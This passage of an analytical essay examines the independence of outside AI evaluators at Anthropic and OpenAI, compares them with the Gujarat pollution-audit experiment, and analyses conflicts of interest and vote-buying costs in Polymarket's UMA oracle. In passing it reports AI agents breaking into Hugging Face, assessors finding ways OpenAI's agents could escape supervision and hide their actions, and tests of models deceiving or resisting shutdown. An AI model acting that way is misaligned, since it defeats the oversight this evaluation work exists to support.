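In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises the consulting firm wide access. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment (whether they do what their developers intend). Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch models take shape in training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, question employees directly, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This is considerably more access than OpenAI has offered anyone so far, but it is still a promise, and Anthropic says many details remain unsettled.

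The arrangement looks much weaker on who chooses the evaluator, who pays it and what other business the two companies do together. Anthropic picked Accenture and pays it. Their joint business group came out of a partnership that Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December. The partnership also included plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude so that they could help other companies use it. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture would be publishing bad news about a product that its own consultants recommend, and it could lose far more than the evaluation fee.

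In a famous case of this problem, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and many people concluded that Andersen had been too anxious to keep its client. Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

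Anthropic argues that Accenture knows how AI goes wrong in practice because it helps many businesses use it. Accenture also has the staff to evaluate AI on a large scale, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture does not depend on Anthropic alone. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI in the same month. That gives it less reason to favour one developer over the other, but a very alarming finding could put customers off both developers.

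The evaluators' open letter opposes other significant business between an embedded evaluator and the company it assesses, which would seem to rule out Accenture. The rule is sensible, even though the signatories are evaluators themselves and might gain from excluding a large competitor. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture isn't exclusive, and Anthropic is talking to non-profits, including METR, about similar work that they would fund themselves.

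### Fees, free credits and the next invitation

METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, disagree about whether an evaluator should take a developer's money. METR refuses fees for its evaluations but accepts access to models and free computing credits. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the result, or grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company can't work on Apollo's evaluation of that company.

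Apollo argues that evaluation should grow into an ordinary industry, and ordinary industries pay for skilled work. An evaluator that relies on donations can only do as much as its donors will fund, and donors have opinions too. An advantage of METR's policy is that nobody can threaten to withhold a fee. The credits give METR a fairly weak financial interest by comparison, because it can't pay salaries with them. They mostly cover the cost of running the developer's model, which METR only needs to run for the evaluation.

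Neither policy addresses whether a developer will invite the evaluator back. Apollo can refuse a fee that depends on an evaluation's result, but that result may still affect its chance of getting another contract. METR has no contract fee to lose, but it can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* describes its evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. METR's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen is labeled "No company involvement". It didn't need permission for that work because anyone can download those models.

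A little arithmetic shows how strong this interest can be. Suppose that after each evaluation a developer invites the same evaluator back with probability q, and that once it stops, it never starts again. The expected number of further evaluations is

q + q² + q³ + … = q / (1 − q)

If q, the chance that each evaluation leads to another, is 90%, the evaluator can expect nine more. If a harsh report permanently lowers q to 60%, it can expect only 1.5. The evaluator therefore loses 7.5 expected evaluations by writing a harsh report, even though nobody offered to pay it for a favorable one. These numbers are invented, but the loss is the same whether the evaluator values the evaluations for the money or for what it can learn from them.

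Losing access to one developer hurts an evaluator more than losing one client hurts an accounting firm with thousands, because only about five companies build the most advanced models. Access also matters more to an evaluator that sincerely cares about safety, since it may think that keeping access will do more good than including one blunt paragraph in a report. That is a respectable reason to soften the report, but it would be hard for the evaluator or anyone else to tell it apart from a bad reason.

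An evaluator's willingness to refuse an assessment is some evidence of independence. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its evaluations, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When an evaluator publishes a refusal, readers know not to count its involvement as approval.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the agreements pilots, and they are quite different from one another.

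| Assessor | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower study than the one METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
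| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The access is still deeper than outsiders usually had before. Developers used to call in evaluators shortly before a release, when training was over. OpenAI's assessors can receive training data, source code and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. With these, they can answer questions that they couldn't answer by testing only the finished model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which also tests models. If a model does well in a test of whether it resists being shut down, an evaluator needs the training data to know whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

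OpenAI still keeps considerable control. In many cases it approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI denies infringement. Each engagement begins with an agreed scope, and METR can set its own priorities only within the training run covered by the agreement. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. A second METR study, of OpenAI's monitoring, is meant to be broader, but the two sides haven't agreed on its scope.

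A narrow scope needn't make an evaluator's findings wrong, but it leaves some questions unexamined. METR may do excellent work on one training run, but a team of six can't investigate a whole company in four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still approves of all four choices and thinks the pilots are worth having as a first step.

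Goodfire's role is the furthest from an arbiter's. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it still has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a client that might later want to buy it, even if it doesn't want to sell today.

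OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, so the company has at least recognised the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers a longer-term standard with four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should still work if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Pilots that last a few weeks or months are presumably near the bottom of that scale.

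### Whom the assessors may talk to

Employees can tell an evaluator which company documents to ask for. According to an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI has approved a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can ask for more names to be added, but an employee can't raise a concern through them without the company's knowledge.

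None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to do so. She finds it hard to call someone's access employee-like if they can't use Slack and may only talk to approved colleagues.

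OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has decent reasons not to hand over every Slack message, since some presumably contain personal matters, legal advice or product plans unrelated to the assessment. Those reasons justify leaving out certain channels or letting assessors search only for agreed subjects, but not excluding Slack entirely.

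This issue became more serious when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, some time between Altman's promise and the November announcement. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz says the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in some form during an outside safety collaboration. Two of the three have linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI denies.

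Outsiders can't settle this from public evidence. A company is entitled to dismiss people who break reasonable rules on secrets, and it often can't defend itself in public without revealing the same secrets or discussing former staff. Former employees have a reason to prefer an explanation that reflects well on them. Whichever account is true, the remaining staff have learned that working with outside evaluators can be risky, and the cautious ones will probably say less.

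All three have criticised the November terms. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing only works if auditors get the access of an employee "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalls that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

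A written rule agreed beforehand would help both sides. It could list the subjects on which any employee may answer an assessor's questions, and forbid retaliation for honest answers about them. If OpenAI later dismissed someone for saying too much, an arbiter could compare what the employee said with the list.

### The last word on publication

In 2025 the public mostly heard about outside testing from the developers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reported assessors' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". Assessors now more often publish under their own names, but the companies still review the text. The terms have varied a lot even for METR:

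- In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- For a review of OpenAI's monitoring system that ended in August, it agreed that OpenAI could remove sensitive material and that it couldn't independently disclose the removals.
- In September, according to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text.

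The monitoring review illustrates the companies' case rather well. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for ways OpenAI's agents could escape supervision. They found several, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. If they had published the method before OpenAI fixed the flaw, other people could have used it, and future models might have learned it from their training data. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

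Companies also want to correct evaluators' mistakes before they spread, since an evaluator who has spent only three weeks in an unfamiliar code base will make some. And they worry that evaluators will pass secrets to a rival.

The evaluators argue that none of this requires the company to control their conclusions. An evaluator can say that monitoring had serious gaps without explaining how to exploit them. If the company can also soften that sentence, readers no longer know whose opinion they are reading. Readers of the monitoring review couldn't see what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this, so readers couldn't tell whether the fixes worked either.

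Apollo got better terms in November. It will publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions and a reader's ability to check them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may also withhold information from the assessors for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

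Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer says that staff switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could check the monitor's records. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, and readers may hold the refusal against OpenAI.

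It is hard to judge whether a removal is really about confidentiality. Anthropic had a serious reason for its large redactions to METR's report on research speed, but they covered most of the evidence on the disputed question. An opinion piece in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold where publication could cause harm. The company could still correct facts and supply more evidence. The published version would keep the evaluator's conclusion and note the reasons for each removal and any important disagreement.

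This seems like the best available compromise. The reviewer would need access to the secrets, and somebody would have to choose and pay him, so the same seven questions would apply to him. But his job would be much smaller than the evaluator's. He would only have to decide whether a particular paragraph was dangerous to publish, and he wouldn't need to keep the developer's goodwill for the next investigation.

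### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most arguments about paid evaluators rely on anecdotes, but *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

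The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover honest work.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
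- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit, roughly where someone would put an invented number to make it look plausible.

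Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Many auditors worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and the same auditor tended to report more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people.

The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, where a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another. This moderate average effect came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

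### What could carry over to AI

Assigning evaluators at random would remove their stake in being invited back. In the arithmetic above, an evaluator that wrote a harsh report lost 7.5 future evaluations because the developer decided whether to invite it back. Under a lottery, it would lose none. The lottery would need enough qualified entrants, though, and the Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. Evaluators also have different skills, so an interpretability company would be a poor choice to investigate a break-in. But even with only two suitable evaluators, a lottery would prevent either from securing the job by being agreeable.

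A central pool is easier to copy. Developers could pay into it according to how much they spend on computing, and a separate body could pay the evaluators. Anthropic says it would like long-term funding to come from the state or a pool. Cost isn't a serious obstacle. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion, or $200 million a year, while METR valued the free credits for its whole Hugging Face investigation at about $400,000, excluding salaries.

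Paying evaluators from a pool does little for their independence if the developer still picks the evaluator, because they still need the developer to choose them. METR is more or less in this position today. It would probably work better if somebody else picked the evaluator and the developer paid a fixed fee.

Repeat measurements would suit some AI questions. A second team could classify a random sample of the transcripts the first team read, or rerun some of its tests, and publish how often the two agreed. This would be particularly useful where evaluators rely on AI to read the transcripts. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, who found that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

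Paying for accuracy is riskier. A measurement of chimney smoke has a correct value, which a second team can check with the same kind of instrument, but there may be no such value when evaluators judge whether an agent intended to deceive someone. If evaluators earned more by agreeing with a second team, they would learn to predict that team's opinion, and an unusual but correct finding would cost them money.

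Two other differences matter more than these details. Gujarat's plants had to accept an audit, whereas a developer under a voluntary scheme could turn away an evaluator it drew but didn't like. The plants also cleaned up because a regulator could punish them, so more truthful reports on AI systems might not change much if nobody could act on them. The experiment tested its changes as a package, so it can't show precisely how much each contributed.

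### Who picks the auditor under the new rules

None of the voluntary commitments of 2026 has taken the choice of evaluator away from developers. At the White House in September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed an accord that commits them to using outside auditors. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI chose all four assessors and negotiated the scope of the work with each, so by its interpretation a developer can do both and still meet the commitment.

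The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which supports its AI Act, has a similar gap. It calls for companies with the most capable models to use qualified independent evaluators in many cases, but the company generally appoints them. This provides some outside scrutiny, but a company can still choose the evaluator most likely to be lenient.

American financial auditors are partly independent of the companies they audit. Since the Enron scandal, a committee of independent directors has had to choose a listed company's auditor and set the auditor's fee, instead of the executives whose accounts are under review. A separate public body inspects the auditors' work. The company still pays the auditor, and its directors still have an interest in its share price, but the law divides powers that AI developers usually keep to themselves. An AI developer could copy much of this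 now by letting directors who own no shares choose the evaluator. Anthropic already has a trust whose members own no shares in the company.

In a commentary on one developer's proposals for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that a government-run assessment service could be quicker to set up and more independent than a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier companies to assess. Taxes would pay for the service and officials would choose its staff, so evaluators would not depend on developers for their next contract. But officials have their own interests, particularly when a government wants its country's companies to beat foreign rivals, and they would have to recruit from the same few dozen organisations as everyone else. They would also need a law that gives them access to companies without an invitation.

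## What happens when the voters who settle a market have money in it?

Readers can find out who a developer's evaluator is and what it stands to lose, but the people who rule on disputed Polymarket questions are mostly anonymous. They may also bet on a question and then vote on its answer. These voters hold tokens of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and they serve as Polymarket's oracle, the mechanism a prediction market uses to determine what happened.

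### From a $750 bond to a vote

Most questions never reach the voters. Polymarket describes the procedure in five steps:

1. Once the outcome seems clear, somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post a bond of the same size. If nobody does, Polymarket pays out on the proposed answer.
3. After a first dispute, somebody proposes an answer again, with another two hours for objections.
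4. A second dispute starts a debate of 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord, where people post evidence and arguments.
5. UMA's token holders then vote, which takes about 48 hours.

UMA splits the vote into two days. On the first day each voter submits a hash of his answer, and on the second he reveals the answer, so nobody can wait and copy the others. A vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has staked, meaning locked up in the voting system. UMA's *DVM 2.0* requires at least 5 million tokens to take part and 65% of all staked tokens to back the same answer. A vote that misses either threshold goes to another round. Anyone who backs a losing answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of his stake (the rate when the system launched in 2023), and the voters on the winning side share those tokens.

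The bonds discourage careless disputes, because a proposer who survives a challenge gets half of the challenger's bond. But they can do little to deter a trader with $100,000 at stake.

Kalshi has no such vote. Like most prediction markets, it settles disputes itself, The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as a market whose operator decides. Traders who dislike a ruling therefore at least know who made it. Kalshi earns its fees whichever side wins, so it has no obvious reason to prefer yes or no, but it presumably wants to avoid conflict with its biggest customers or its regulator.

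Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve. Its own staff used to settle these disputes, but according to the Journal, it began handing them to UMA in early 2022, when it reached a settlement with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The Journal also reports that relying on UMA's scattered token holders helped Polymarket argue that it was an offshore platform outside US rules. The decision thus moved from a company with a general interest in keeping customers to voters who may have a stake in a particular outcome.

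Since then Polymarket has changed who may propose an answer, but the same voters still decide disputes. In September 2025 UMA let it restrict proposals in chosen markets to people with a good record. Polymarket's help page still says that anyone can propose an answer, which may be true only of unrestricted markets. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) put the list of approved proposers at 177 addresses and reported that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a first-month comparison. Those figures cover only one month and come from the organisation that made the change. By May 2026, traders had disputed more than 1,150 bets that year, more than in all of 2025, although trading had also grown a great deal.

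Newer software gives approved insiders a larger role. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) explains that UMA's automation opens each question and an approved "resolver" must finalise each answer, while Polymarket's administrators can set a result directly. The audit assumes that all these people are honest. The software sets no limit on how long a market can stay unresolved.

### Voting with the crowd

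UMA says its penalty pushes voters towards the correct answer. It does so only if each voter expects the others to vote for the correct answer too. Suppose a voter has staked tokens worth s dollars and thinks yes will win with probability q. His expected penalties are

voting yes: 0.001 × s × (1 − q)

voting no: 0.001 × s × q

Voting Yes is cheaper whenever q is above 50%. Neither expression includes what really happened, which matters only if it affects how other people vote. If everyone expects a particular answer to win, voting for it is cheapest, even if it is false. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, object to rewarding agreement with the majority because it makes arbiters predict each other's reports instead of giving their own opinions.

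A large holder whose preference is known can change how others expect a vote to end. Suppose one person holds 25% of the staked tokens and has told people he favours no. To reach 65%, yes then needs 87% of everyone else's tokens (65 of the remaining 75 points), while no needs only 53% (40 of 75). If the evidence clearly favours yes and 80% of the other tokens follow it, yes gets 60% and the vote goes to another round. A small voter who saw that result might reasonably decide that the large holder would eventually win and switch to no, even if he still thought the evidence favoured yes.

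Something like this may have happened in March 2025, in a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues say that no qualifying agreement existed, yet the market settled as yes. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that a single actor used 25% of the voting power. Under a 65% rule, that actor couldn't have won alone, so many other voters must have chosen the same answer. They may have misread the evidence, held yes shares, or expected yes to win.

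Hiding votes for a day doesn't prevent this, because people can announce their intentions on Discord. Voters can also watch UMA.rocks, a start-up that pools its clients' tokens and lets a committee vote with them. It cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes, according to the Journal, and some traders treat it as a sign of how the vote will go.

The penalty is large enough to make a voter with no bet follow the crowd, but too small to keep a voter with a decent-sized bet honest. Somebody with $10,000 of tokens risks $10 on each vote. If he also holds 20,000 yes shares and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his vote will decide the outcome, voting yes is worth $20 to him.

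### What it costs to buy a ruling

A rich trader could buy enough tokens to decide the vote himself. Suppose $16 million worth of tokens are already staked, none of them his (all the figures in this example are invented). To hold 65% of the total, he would have to stake about $30 million, or about 1.86 times as much as everyone else combined, because his own tokens enlarge the total.

He can sell the tokens afterwards, so he doesn't lose the whole amount. Let C be what he pays for them, r the fraction of that price he gets back, and G his gain on the bet. The attack pays when

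G > (1 − r) × C

If C is $30 million and r is 0.8, he loses $6 million on the tokens, so the attack is profitable if he gains more than that. He could do so by buying 7 million shares in the losing answer at an average of 5 cents, which would cost him $350,000 and pay $7 million.

UMA treats whichever answer wins as correct, so a successful attacker pays no penalty and even collects part of what the honest voters lose. The main deterrent is the expectation that traders would stop trusting UMA and its token would crash. If r fell to 0.2, the attacker would need to gain more than $24 million. But the price will crash only if people recognise the attack, and they may not if the question is badly worded.

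Ambiguous questions are also much cheaper to capture. If half of the existing tokens would have been voted his way anyway, the attacker needs to stake about $7 million to reach 65%. A ruling that half the voters sincerely supported probably wouldn't lower the token's price much, so he might recover 95% of his money. His loss would be about $340,000, which many bets could cover.

Disputed questions can attract a lot of money. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a market that was disputed because an interim agreement might not have met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. But a market's size overstates what an attacker could win if it counts the same share each time someone resells it. The attacker can take money only from people who hold the other side, and buying millions of losing shares will raise their price.

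Buying $30 million of a thinly traded token would push up its price, making the attack more expensive. Polymarket might also overrule the vote, as it has on rare occasions. If the attacker expected that to happen half the time, he would need a possible gain of $12 million instead of $6 million. But someone who already owns the tokens doesn't have to buy them, and he can vote with the same tokens on several markets in one round and combine his gains.

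### What the voting records show

The Journal compared Polymarket's trading data with UMA's voting records, both of which are public. Over the previous year it could link at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes. (The Journal's publisher has a data partnership with Polymarket, which it disclosed, and which would hardly have encouraged the story.)

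These findings show that conflicts of interest are common. The true rate is probably higher, because a careful voter would keep his bets in a wallet that nobody can connect to him. The findings don't show that any ruling was wrong. A voter with a Polymarket account may have had no bet on the disputed question, and one voter with a small bet may not have changed the result. The figures also don't show how the voters with bets voted. It would be more informative to compare their votes with other voters' votes in the same disputes, and then to recount each dispute without the votes of those who had bets.

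James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a few traders who had lost money and wanted somebody to blame. Some of them surely fit that description. Garrick Wilhelm of British Columbia bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah wouldn't agree to a ceasefire, and lost when holders of 87% of the tokens voted that Israel's truce with Lebanon counted. He maintains that the rules were on his side. The 87% majority doesn't settle who was right, because voters could have reached it by following the evidence or by following the crowd, but Wilhelm's loss isn't evidence of manipulation either.

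Polymarket replies that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. The dataset in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rate, with 4,334 disputes for 2,123,464 proposed answers up to September 2026. This low rate is less reassuring for someone betting on a question that depends on a disputed word than for someone betting on basketball, because many of the undisputed proposals presumably concerned things like match results.

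Even among the disputes, many were routine. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026:

| Ruling | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early to say | 1,792 | 54% |
| Yes | 823 | 25% |
| No | 640 | 19% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2% |

In the largest group, somebody had proposed an answer before the market was ready for one. Some of these votes may not have affected a payout. OpenZeppelin explains that after a first dispute, the token holders still vote on the original proposal, but Polymarket ignores the result and follows the replacement. The published totals don't show whether the one in five disputes in which a voter had a bet were mostly harmless cases or included most of the serious ones.

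A voter who goes by "Scout" on Discord told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputed contracts while voting on them. He defended the practice, saying that voters with nothing at stake spend at most five minutes on the evidence and that the alternative to people like him is "morons with no conflict of interest". He sat on UMA.rocks' voting committee until the company dismissed him in April 2026 over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies.

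He has a point about effort, which resembles the argument for using advocates as investigators. But a trader who has already bought yes shares has a reason to look for evidence supporting yes, and to vote yes whatever he finds. UMA could benefit from his research by letting him argue on Discord but not vote. However, UMA doesn't know who he is, so he could vote from another wallet.

### Paying arbiters more than a lie would earn

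Freeman and colleagues accept that arbiters will have bets in the market, and try to make honest reporting more profitable than lying anyway. They first tie the payout to the fraction of arbiters who report yes. If 7 out of 10 do, a yes share pays 70 cents instead of a dollar. With m arbiters, each can therefore change the value of a share by only 1/m of a dollar.

The market also charges a trading fee to pay the arbiters. It pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays both if their reports match. To avoid simply rewarding the popular answer, it pays more for agreement on the answer that arbiters expected less. An arbiter who has seen evidence for yes puts the probability that another arbiter has also seen evidence for yes at μ₁, and one who has seen evidence for no puts it at μ₀. If c is the midpoint of μ₁ and μ₀, each arbiter in a pair earns k × (1 − c) when both report yes and k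 × c when both report no, where k sets the scale of the payments.

With these payments, an arbiter who lies loses k × δ / 2 on average, where δ is the difference between μ₁ and μ₀. If he holds n shares, his lie gains him n/m dollars on them. He therefore does best to tell the truth when

k ≥ 2n / (m × δ)

Suppose one of ten arbiters owns 1,000 yes shares. If he falsely reports yes, the value of each share rises by 10 cents and he gains $100. On a clear question, where everyone reads the evidence similarly, δ might be 0.8, and k has to be at least $250. On a vague question, δ might be 0.2, and k has to be at least $1,000. The payments have to be four times as large because an arbiter who lies about a vague question is much less likely to disagree with his partner.

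Adding arbiters doesn't reduce the total cost, because each one has less influence on the result but also gets a smaller share of the money, and the two effects cancel out.

The mechanism requires the arbiters to be distinct people with verifiable identities and a limit on how much each can bet. It helps to assign them after trading closes, so that nobody can place a large bet knowing that he will judge it. In the worst case that Freeman and colleagues consider, a perfectly clear question needs a fee of between 4% and 5%, and even then no arbiter may account for more than a thousandth of the money at risk, or $1,000 if $1 million is at risk. The limits are looser if each person can trade only once. UMA meets hardly any of these conditions, since its voters are anonymous and can bet as much as they like.

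The guarantee also holds only for an arbiter who believes the others are telling the truth. If all of them agreed to report yes without looking at the evidence, each would still do best to go along, and might earn more than if they had all been honest. The fractional payout works for dividing money between traders, but a developer can't release 70% of a model because 70% of the arbiters think it is safe.

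### A stake that voters can really lose

The design in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* keeps a yes-or-no result and attacks the weakness in the capture formula, which is that a successful attacker keeps his tokens. Before a vote, the system estimates the most that anyone could gain from a false ruling, for example from the value of all the bets still open. It lets the vote go ahead only if

total stake ≥ possible gain / 0.65

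A market with $13 million in open bets would need $20 million of stake behind it. An attacker needs 65% of that stake to win, so he would risk $13 million to gain at most $13 million. The system also checks that voters aren't using the same tokens to back too many markets at once.

The market pays out as soon as the vote is decided, but the winning voters' tokens stay locked for a while. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a second authority. If the authority finds that the ruling was wrong, the payout stands, but the authority takes the tokens of those who voted for the ruling and uses them to compensate the traders who lost. In the earlier formula, r falls to zero for a proven attacker.

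Voters also need a reason to study the evidence, so the system offers a reward for each vote. Liu and colleagues simulated this with historical data from Polymarket and UMA. If checking a question costs a voter $1 on average, a reward of about $120 or less was enough for 99% of the markets that had sufficient stake. If checking costs $4, the reward needed was about $480, which is still less than a single proposer's bond.

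The paper had to exclude 24 of roughly 3,000 markets because the open bets were too large for all of UMA's staked tokens to secure. This is presented as a finding about UMA's security. The true number of insecure markets could be lower, since an attacker can't realistically own every losing share. It could also be higher, because under UMA's present rules a successful attacker loses only what his tokens drop in value, which may be a fraction of his stake.

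The guarantee depends on the generous assumptions that someone appeals every false ruling in time and that the second authority always rules correctly. That authority would need to have no stake in the outcome, so the scheme still requires a disinterested judge. It would need one less often, though, because the authority would hear only appeals and most voters would presumably vote honestly if they expected to lose their tokens otherwise.

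Liu and colleagues also assume that every question has a definite answer, which voters can find from public evidence. They explicitly exclude ambiguous markets, such as the one on Strategy's bitcoin sale. Many disputes about AI would meet neither condition. In a market on why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, voters in July 2026 would have had a day or two to argue over OpenAI's first public account. A month later, METR used private transcripts to correct part of that account. Confiscating the tokens of everyone who had believed OpenAI would have punished them for not seeing evidence that wasn't public.

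AI markets that settle on a leaderboard's standings at a fixed hour leave voters very little to decide. Polymarket already settles some bets on cryptocurrency prices with an automatic data feed instead of a vote, and it could presumably do the same for a leaderboard. A contract on whether a company had achieved AGI, or whether an attack was "unprompted", would leave voters much more to decide, like the contract on a "permanent" peace.

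### Employees who know the answer

A trader with inside knowledge can profit without influencing the ruling. Someone at an AI laboratory may know next week's release date, an unpublished benchmark score or the details of an incident, and can bet on it before it becomes public. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, including Polymarket. It also cited an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales, which found 13 new accounts that bet about $300,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing looks suspicious, but rumours of a launch often spread outside a company, and the fact that the accounts were new doesn't prove that their owners worked at OpenAI.

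Some people defend such trading because it makes prices more accurate. That is a fair argument for a release date, where the employee moves the price towards something the public will soon learn anyway, although the people who sold him their shares may object. The argument is much weaker for an incident that the developer is keeping quiet. An employee who knows the incident happened may bet on "no" because he expects the developer to stay silent past the deadline, and his bet makes the market look reassuring.

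Evaluators and benchmark makers can be insiders too, like the developer's staff. An embedded evaluator may know what its report will say weeks before publication, and a benchmark maker may know a model's score before launch day. Each can also affect the result, by choosing a publication date or deciding how to treat an odd run. Rules like Apollo Research's on employees' financial interests ought to cover bets on the next model from the company being evaluated.

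Employers can easily forbid these bets but will struggle to detect them. Kalshi must identify its customers, so it could in principle check them against a laboratory's staff list. A wallet on Polymarket's international exchange needn't carry a name, and an employee could use one wallet to bet on an incident at his company, then use UMA tokens in another to vote on whether it happened.

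## Can AI models act as arbiters?

A language model owns no UMA tokens and can't bet on the question it decides, so some people want models to replace the voters. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, explains how this would work. The contract's creator names an exact version of a model, writes its prompt, and lists the sources it may consult. These details go onto a blockchain, where nobody can change them, and traders can read them before they bet. After the event, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer decides who gets paid.

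### A model fixed in advance

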